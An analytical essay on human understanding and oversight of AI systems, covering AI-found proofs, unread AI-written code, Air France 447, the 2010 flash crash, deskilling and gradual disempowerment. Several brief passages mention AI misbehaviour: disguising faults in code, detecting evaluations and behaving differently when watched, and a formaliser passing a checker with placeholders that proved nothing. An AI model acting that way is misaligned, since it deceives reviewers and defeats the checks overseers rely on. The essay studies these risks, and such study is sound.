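Heidari and Mohseni expect the share of verified results that people understand to fall if AI output grows faster than people can absorb it. This share can fall even while people understand as much new mathematics each year as before. If mathematicians can understand 50 new results a year, and AI systems verify 100 one year, 200 the next and 400 the year after, the share drops from 50% to 12.5%. The drop becomes serious when other work relies on the results that nobody understands. They therefore want researchers to state in their papers whether anyone can explain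 an AI-found result and whether an argument depends on one that nobody can explain. They would prioritize findings whose failure would do serious damage and findings that many others depend on.

Scientists have always relied on things they don't personally understand, but Heidari and Mohseni argue that some other person usually did understand them and could answer questions. They discuss the four-colour theorem, which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved by using a computer to check more cases than any person could. Mathematicians came to accept the proof partly because people had designed its strategy and could understand the program. An AI-generated proof may not follow any strategy that a person understands.

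In *The Industrialization of Research*, Jeannot (2026) fears that AI systems will produce theories that predict correctly but that no human can comprehend. Jeannot compares this to chess engines, whose moves people trust because the engine wins. The comparison suits systems that only output predictions better than it suits proofs, because a proof is an argument and an engine's move comes without one.

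Jeannot's own examples also count somewhat against this fear. In February 2026 the computer scientist Donald Knuth described how Claude Opus 4.6 had taken a few hours to solve a combinatorics problem that he had worked on for several weeks. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane. The disproof used tools from algebraic number theory that mathematicians already had but had not thought to apply to this problem. Later results may be stranger, but so far the AI mathematics that people have studied seems to be surprising in ways they can follow.

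### Code that nobody has read

Companies have a stronger incentive to use code they don't understand, because they can often sell it as long as it works. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written more than 90% of its code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). In the third quarter, code contributed per engineer per day was more than 45 times its 2024 level. Engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing code line by line.

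As a hypothetical example, an engineer who contributed 100 lines of code a day in 2024 would now contribute 4,500. Reading them once, at 400 lines an hour, would take more than 11 hours, which is longer than a working day. The real workload depends on how much of the code is routine or generated from templates, and a count of contributions doesn't measure how much people read. But it is hard to see how anyone could review 45 times as much code as carefully as before.

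An engineer who opens an unread file may still find it clear, because most code is written in a language designed for people and has named parts that do limited jobs. If so, the code is like the wholesaler's unread records, and the company could pay someone to read any part of it.

A program can be short enough to read easily and still be hard to understand if its parts interact. Suppose a program has 30 settings that can each be on or off. If each affects a separate part of the program, a reviewer can understand it by considering 60 cases, two for each setting. If every setting can change the effect of every other, the reviewer may have to consider 2³⁰ combinations, or more than a billion. The two programs could be the same length, and an engineer could read either in an afternoon but would understand only the first. People write tangled programs too, but AI systems could make them more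 common, because they can keep a tangled program working after a human team would have given up and rewritten it. AI systems could also make tangled programs rarer, if companies asked them to spend some of their effort on simplifying code.

Companies can learn a lot about code without reading all of it. Automated tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the correct ones. This resembles proof checking, except that a proof covers every case and a test covers only the cases someone tried. Sampling also helps. If engineers carefully review 300 randomly chosen changes and find no serious fault, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all changes have one.

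That result would be useful for predicting the overall outcome, but less useful for predicting when the system will fail. If the company makes 20,000 changes a month, just under 1% could still mean almost 200 serious faults, and the sample would not show where they are. Sampling also depends on reviewers recognising a fault when they see one. They might miss a fault that an AI system had disguised on purpose, or one that appears only when two harmless-looking changes interact.

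If nobody reads a file that an AI system wrote, no person may ever have understood it. When a programmer writes a file by hand, at least one person has understood it, and colleagues can ask that person about it later. Colleagues can also ask an AI system to explain the code it wrote, but studies of models' explanations show that people can easily find one convincing without being able to predict anything from it.

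People may also become less able to read code. Heidari and Mohseni cite an experiment in which people learned to use an unfamiliar programming library. Those who had AI help later understood the concepts less well and were worse at finding errors, and they hadn't saved significant time. The result may not apply to experienced engineers reviewing familiar code, since the participants were learning something new. But if it holds more widely, code that is readable today could become hard to understand because fewer people have the skill to read it. Training would solve that problem, but longer deadlines wouldn't.

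### What field observation cannot show

Records of actual use show what people managed to follow, but they are poor evidence of why people failed to follow the rest. Between 2024 and 2026, models became more capable, did more reasoning without writing it out, handled long inputs better and were trained in new ways, all at the same time. Any of these changes could have made them harder to monitor. The leading models' context windows stayed at about a million tokens for much of that period, which is evidence against window size as the cause. But the amount of context models could use effectively grew a great deal, so how much they hold and use together may still have contributed.

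Such records also don't show what people could do with more time. A manuscript that three specialists failed to understand and one that no specialist has opened both appear in the record as results that nobody can explain. Similarly, an engineer who approves a code change after two minutes may have understood it at once or may have given up. A funder could investigate this with OpenAI's manuscripts by picking fifty at random, paying suitable mathematicians to spend a month on each, and having them explain the main idea to a colleague who hadn't read it. If they succeeded with nearly all, lack of time was the main obstacle. If they failed with half, the funder could compare those proofs with the others to see whether they were longer or depended on more things at once.

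## Past cases of relying on systems that nobody fully understands

People relied on systems that nobody fully understood long before AI agents existed. After a serious failure, investigators sometimes reconstruct what each person saw and did almost second by second. Nobody has yet done this for the users of an AI system. Two of these reconstructions matter for the forecast because they describe people who lost track of automated systems within minutes, even though those systems held very little information.

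### Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air safety investigators BEA, describes the flight's last minutes. The plane measured its airspeed with Pitot probes, which are tubes facing the oncoming air. Just after 2:10 a.m. UTC, ice crystals probably blocked the probes, the measured speeds stopped agreeing, and the autopilot switched itself off. The captain was resting, so the two copilots had to fly by hand.

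The flight computers also switched out of their usual mode, which keeps the pilots from stalling the plane, into one that did not. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift, and pilots recover by lowering the nose. The copilot at the controls raised the nose, and the plane climbed about 3,000 feet and lost speed. Forty-six seconds after the autopilot had switched off, a stall warning began and sounded continuously for 54 seconds. Neither copilot mentioned it. The captain returned as it was ending but didn't identify the stall either, and the plane hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the trouble began.

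The crew could not work out what their instruments were responding to. Several computers had detected that the speed readings disagreed, but each reported only how its own functions were affected, so no message on the screen named the cause. The bars that show pilots where to steer disappeared and came back several times, and sometimes showed a nose-up command.

The stall warning was the most misleading of all, because anyone who relied on it alone would have learned to raise the nose when they needed to lower it. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated their readings of the wing's angle as invalid and silenced the warning. Lowering the nose made the readings valid again and brought the warning back. On at least two occasions the pilot seems to have reacted by pulling the nose up, and the warning stopped.

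A bigger memory would not have helped the copilots much, because the facts they needed would have fitted on a postcard. Eleven seconds after the autopilot switched off, the other copilot correctly said that they had lost the speeds. Air France had a procedure for this, but neither copilot called for it. They had very little time, and another alarm sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the stall warning. They had also never trained at high altitude for this failure or for flying by hand.

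Investigators took more than three years to explain the crash. Searchers found the wreck 3,900 metres down in April 2011 and recovered the flight recorders a month later, 23 months after the crash. Investigators had the flight data and the cockpit recording within three days of starting to read the recorders, and BEA published a third interim report that July. These records let investigators quickly establish what had happened, but they needed another year and a new working group on human factors to explain why the crew had acted as they did.

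Air France made some fixes much sooner. By 11 June 2009, ten days after the crash, it had replaced all its probes of that type, which made the failure less likely without requiring anyone to understand it better. It also added simulator sessions in which pilots flew at high altitude without the usual protections. BEA later recommended showing pilots the wing's angle directly and training them to deal with surprise.

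In the years before the crash, airlines had reported probes icing up, and crews had repeatedly failed to apply the procedure. Because those flights had not strayed far from their paths, Airbus, Air France and the regulators thought the risk was under control. The safe landings had hidden the fact that many pilots did not know what to do.

### The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell by nearly 1,000 points, then recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. Staff of the two main US market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, traced the trigger to an investment company that wanted to sell 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts worth $4.1 billion. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the company used a program that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

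That rule is sensible when heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers, but that afternoon high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were passing the same contracts back and forth. In one 14-second stretch, they traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold, according to official figures in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. If such trading doubles the volume from 40,000 contracts a minute to 80,000, a program following the 9% rule raises its sales from 3,600 a minute to 7,200, even though there are no new buyers. By then, orders to buy the futures had shrunk from $6 billion at the start of the day to $58 million.

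The selling program was very easy to understand. It needed one number from the previous minute, and its owner could have predicted exactly how many contracts it would sell at any given volume. But people failed to predict how it would interact with other firms' programs, whose rules were trade secrets. A perfect memory would not have made this easier. The case fits Horvitz and West's concern about exchanges between AI agents much better than it fits a forecast based on context windows.

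A five-second pause seems to have ended the fall in futures. Duffy (2010), who headed CME Group, the company that runs the futures exchange, told the US Senate that an automatic safeguard halted trading after the price dropped 12.75 points in about half a second. The safeguard was triggered by the speed of the drop, so it could work without anyone diagnosing the cause. CME points out that futures then stopped falling, while share prices, which had no such safeguard, kept dropping steeply. CME has an interest in praising its own product, but the timing and the contrast between the two markets are fairly strong evidence that the pause worked. Some shares briefly traded for a penny, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

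Working out the causes took far longer. CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) appeared after 12 days, and CFTC's *STAFF REPORT ON MAY 6, 2010 MARKET EVENTS* dates the final findings to 30 September, almost five months after the crash. Los Angeles Times' *$4.1-billion trade set off Wall Street ‘flash crash,’ report finds* (2010) notes that high-frequency traders had been widely blamed before then. CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) said in *Crash Cart* that there was no single culprit. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel, and he pleaded guilty the following year. But regulators had introduced automatic pauses for individual shares in June 2010, before they had a complete explanation.

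### Relying on what other people know

Disasters like these are rare, and relying on poorly understood systems usually goes well. Air France alone was operating around 350,000 flights a year, and hardly any of its passengers could have explained how a plane stays in the air.

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that most knowledge works this way. One of his examples is a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment. Many did not know how their colleagues had arrived at some of the numbers. Hardwig concluded that either people can know things through evidence that only others hold, or the knowledge belongs to the group rather than to any one member. He also thought that deferring to an expert is often more rational than thinking for oneself.

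This is another reason to doubt the forecast's premise about limits. However, each part of the experiment Hardwig described had someone who could answer for it, and the wholesaler's manager may find nobody who can answer for the model's memo.

Doctors have successfully relied on treatments that nobody fully understood. Surgeons began using ether in the 1840s, and researchers still disagree about how general anaesthetics cause unconsciousness. Aspirin was on sale for about seventy years before John Vane explained its main effect in 1971. A randomised trial can show that a drug works without explaining how, because it compares groups of patients that differ only by treatment and chance.

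Lithium is a harder case because an effective dose is close to a toxic one. The Australian psychiatrist John Cade reported in 1949 that it calmed patients with mania, and nobody has yet fully explained why. Doctors manage the danger with blood tests, usually aiming for 0.6 to 1.0 millimoles per litre and treating levels above 1.5 as toxic. This gives them a good idea of when the drug will do harm, even without a full explanation of how it works.

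Thalidomide's track record in adults did not reveal its danger to unborn children. Its makers sold it from 1957 as a safe sedative, and it did help adults sleep, but it harmed more than 10,000 unborn children before its withdrawal. In 1998 the US regulator approved it for a complication of leprosy, on condition that patients follow strict rules to prevent pregnancy. Researchers did not identify the protein through which it damages embryos until 2010, so for twelve years doctors relied on limits on its use instead of an understanding of the mechanism.

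### Which substitutes work for AI systems

People who rely on trials and track records assume that they will use the same thing they tested. This is true of aspirin, which will contain the same molecule next year, but an AI model may be quite different by then. The wholesaler's record of twenty-six successes in thirty cases is already weak evidence, since it is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 70% to 95%, and updating the model makes the record less relevant. The wholesaler could rerun the thirty old cases on the new version before switching, which takes little effort and is worth doing. It would learn less from this if the model were an agent that negotiates with suppliers, because a rerun can't show how the suppliers would have responded.

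Another difference from drugs is that AI systems can sometimes tell when they are being tested, as in the test where Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in nearly every run whether someone was evaluating it.

Aviation has had a version of this problem with its flight crews for decades. BEA notes that crews know what inspectors expect, even on unannounced visits, and generally manage not to show bad habits. Inspectors saw only about one Air France flight in 4,000, and they never found the weaknesses that mattered on flight 447. An internal Air France review of past accidents and incidents did find them, including poor handling skills among some long-haul pilots. With AI systems, too, people may learn more from records of ordinary work than from scheduled tests, though a model that suspects it is being watched could also behave well during ordinary work.

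Redundancy depends on the parts failing independently. The A330 had three Pitot probes. If each failed independently on one flight in 1,000, all three would fail together on one flight in a billion. If a single cloud can block all three, they will fail together nearly as often as any one of them fails. After the crash, European regulators limited each aircraft to one probe of the previous manufacturer's newer design. When a manager asks the same model three times, the answers can share a flaw, as three probes of the same make can. A model from another company is a better check, but it has probably learned from much of the same text and may make some of the same mistakes.

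Limits on use carry over more easily, because the manager can set them without understanding the model. For example, a manager might let an agent place orders of up to €10,000 but not end a contract. Such limits have to cover the total as well as each step. The program that sold 75,000 futures contracts in 2010 sold them in many small orders, and an agent could spend €2 million by placing 200 orders of €10,000, each within its limit.

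Being able to stop a system is useful only if stopping it is safe. A market can pause for five seconds, but an aeroplane can't stop in mid-air. When the A330's autopilot switched itself off, two pilots had to take over a difficult job they weren't ready for. Stopping an agent halfway through moving the wholesaler's deliveries to a new supplier is riskier than pausing a market but less risky than an autopilot switching off in flight. Some customers might get two deliveries and others none, unless someone at the company can still do the scheduling by hand.

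### Losing the skill to take over

The best-known evidence that people lose such skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In a 2025 paper in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI system to highlight suspicious growths on the screen. The centres then used it for some examinations and not for others, depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

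| Examinations | Patients | Share with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

The doctors' unaided detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. If AI caused the drop, the doctors lost about a fifth of their detection rate within three months.

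That "if" is very uncertain, because the study compared periods before and after AI was introduced, and other things changed too. The centres did 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795, so the doctors may have been more rushed. The detection rate *with* AI in the second period was also slightly lower than the rate without it in the first. That difference could be chance, but randomised trials have generally found that AI raises detection, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas or the work may have become harder. The study is a good reason to run a randomised trial of deskilling, but it would be rash to treat the 6 points as a settled estimate of the effect.

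Flight 447 is weaker evidence of skill loss than people sometimes suggest. The copilot at the controls had flown 368 hours in the previous six months but made only 16 landings, so the automation must have done most of the flying. But the BEA found that he had never trained to fly by hand at high altitude. His airline hadn't taught him that skill, which is an easier problem to fix than pilots forgetting it.

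MIT's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) summarises a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar of what happens when a whole society relies on AI advice. In the model, good decisions require both general knowledge, such as how shares differ from bonds, and knowledge of one's own situation. People who make the effort to learn usually acquire both, and some of what they learn adds to shared knowledge. A programmer who fixes a rare bug, for example, may post the solution online. AI advice about a person's own situation removes much of the reason to make that effort, so less is added to shared knowledge, which needs constant renewal because the world changes.

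An example with invented numbers shows how this could lead to collapse. Suppose a profession's stock of general knowledge stands at 100 and loses a tenth each year, while the profession's members add 10 a year, which keeps it steady. AI then halves their additions to 5. The stock falls towards 50, slowly enough that nobody is alarmed. But suppose that below 60 the profession knows too little for learning to seem worthwhile, and people stop adding anything. The stock falls below 60 in the sixteenth year and then declines towards zero.

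In the economists' model, moderately accurate AI can leave people better off, while very accurate AI can leave them worse off. This leads them to a policy of a temporary moratorium on AI agents followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy. But a hospital would probably not choose a system that misses more tumours so that its doctors stay alert. Gentler measures also help in the model. Sharing knowledge more widely makes collapse less likely, and mandatory training keeps people learning whatever AI can do.

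The model's assumption about where general knowledge comes from is its weakest point when applied to late 2026. According to MIT's summary, AI's own discoveries would help, but public knowledge would still erode unless their contribution were very strong. AI systems now produce important theorems, so that contribution may be larger than the economists expected, but a theorem that nobody has studied doesn't help anyone decide whether to trust the next one.

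### How much understanding people need to keep

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that people must understand a certain minimum about a task to oversee an AI system meaningfully, which they call the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. It doesn't require people to be able to do the whole job by hand. The wholesaler's manager would need to be able to check the memo's claims, work out which assumption had failed if costs went up, and recognise decisions that the model should not be making.

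They also argue that more accurate AI doesn't remove the danger, since rare failures give people less practice and less warning. Flight 447 fits this argument well. Their claim that oversight collapses suddenly below the threshold has much less support. They offer reasons to expect a collapse but no measurements, and the colonoscopy study, which compared only two periods, can't distinguish a sudden collapse from a steady decline. The difference matters for training, because every hour helps a little if the decline is steady, but a threshold would make some hours nearly useless and others vital.

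In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose a way to test what decision-makers understand. Before approving an AI system, decision-makers would have to show that they can explain the case for its safety, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. They would also list what they don't understand and say whether it matters. That list may be the most useful part, since flight 447's crew would have been safer if their airline had known what the crew didn't know. Barrett and colleagues applied the method to a fictional robotics company but have not yet tried the tests on real decision-makers.

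Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, argues for keeping experts even when machines do the routine work, just as an automated water plant still employs people who know chemistry. Park wants AI systems to state their most important claims in a form that a computer can check, but warns that such checking needs experts too. When one team had an automated system formalise the disproof of Erdős's conjecture on distances, the system filled gaps with placeholders that passed the checker but proved nothing. Claude's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem suggests that machines now need much less help with formalising proofs, though people still have to check that the formal statement is the right one.

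### Accountability and control

If the people operating a system can't model it, it may be unfair to blame them when it fails. Lin and colleagues worry that a human "in the loop" who understands too little mainly serves as someone to blame. In the case of flight 447, the French courts eventually held the companies responsible. Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) reports that an appeals court convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter, overturning a 2023 acquittal that had found carelessness but no certain causal link. According to Airways, the court held that they could have dealt with known risks sooner, including icy probes and poor training. France 24's *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* (2026) adds that Airbus will appeal. If the verdict stands, it suggests that companies are responsible for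 gaps in understanding that they knew about and didn't address. But the verdict came 17 years after the crash, and the fine was €225,000 for each company.

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, asks what would happen if a superintelligent AI had binding authority over people within a limited area. Theories of government assume that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Citizens must be able to follow the reasons for a law, recognize abuses of power, and judge how well officials have done. Rost tests this arrangement against six requirements, from legitimacy to resilience, and finds that it fails four. Better institutions might fix two of the failures, but the other two would need new political theory, because people could not follow the AI's reasons and would have no effective way to contest its power.

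Rost also points out that courts, elections and audits normally back one another up, but would weaken together if they all depended on people being able to understand the same AI. The three Pitot probes had the same problem. But Rost's argument is about authority, and the wholesaler's model only gives advice. The manager can ignore the memo, so most of Rost's objections don't apply until the company lets the model make the decision itself.

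In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how people might lose control without anyone formally handing it over. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need human workers, consumers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems took over most of these roles, institutions would have less reason to respond to what people want. Pressure in one area would also spread to others, as when companies that no longer need many workers lobby for laws that suit them.

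People could lose their bargaining power even if they understood every AI system perfectly, much as citizens of some oil-rich states understand their governments well but have little hold over them. Poor understanding would make the shift harder to notice and reverse. However, the argument holds only if AI replaces people very widely, and voters who saw that happening could still use the power they have to slow it down or secure a share of the gains.

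### When good results are enough

One reply to these worries is that people should judge systems by their results. Patients accept anaesthetics even though the mechanism is uncertain, and refusing would be far more dangerous. Rost discusses a principled version of this reply, which comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz. Raz holds that an authority is legitimate if following it helps people act on their own reasons better than relying on their own judgment would. They need to be able to assess its record, but not to understand its reasoning.

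Good results can even outweigh a real loss of skill. Suppose the Polish study is right that doctors' unaided detection rate falls from 28.4% to 22.4%, and suppose a better AI system raises the rate with AI to 35%. Patients as a group would be better off as long as doctors used the system in at least 48% of examinations. A clinic whose system rarely breaks down could reasonably accept that trade. But the study recorded a rate with AI of only 25.3%, which is below the original 28.4%, so no amount of use would make up for the loss.

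The reply is weakest where the results come late or not at all. Before 2009, airlines judged the icing of probes by its results, and every case they knew of had ended in a safe landing. The wholesaler, too, would never see the results of the choice it didn't make. But the manager could try something between obeying the memo and ignoring it. The company could move a third of the supplier's orders elsewhere for three months, then compare their costs and late deliveries with those of the orders that stayed. It would then have some results to judge by, and a supplier to go back to if the model was wrong.
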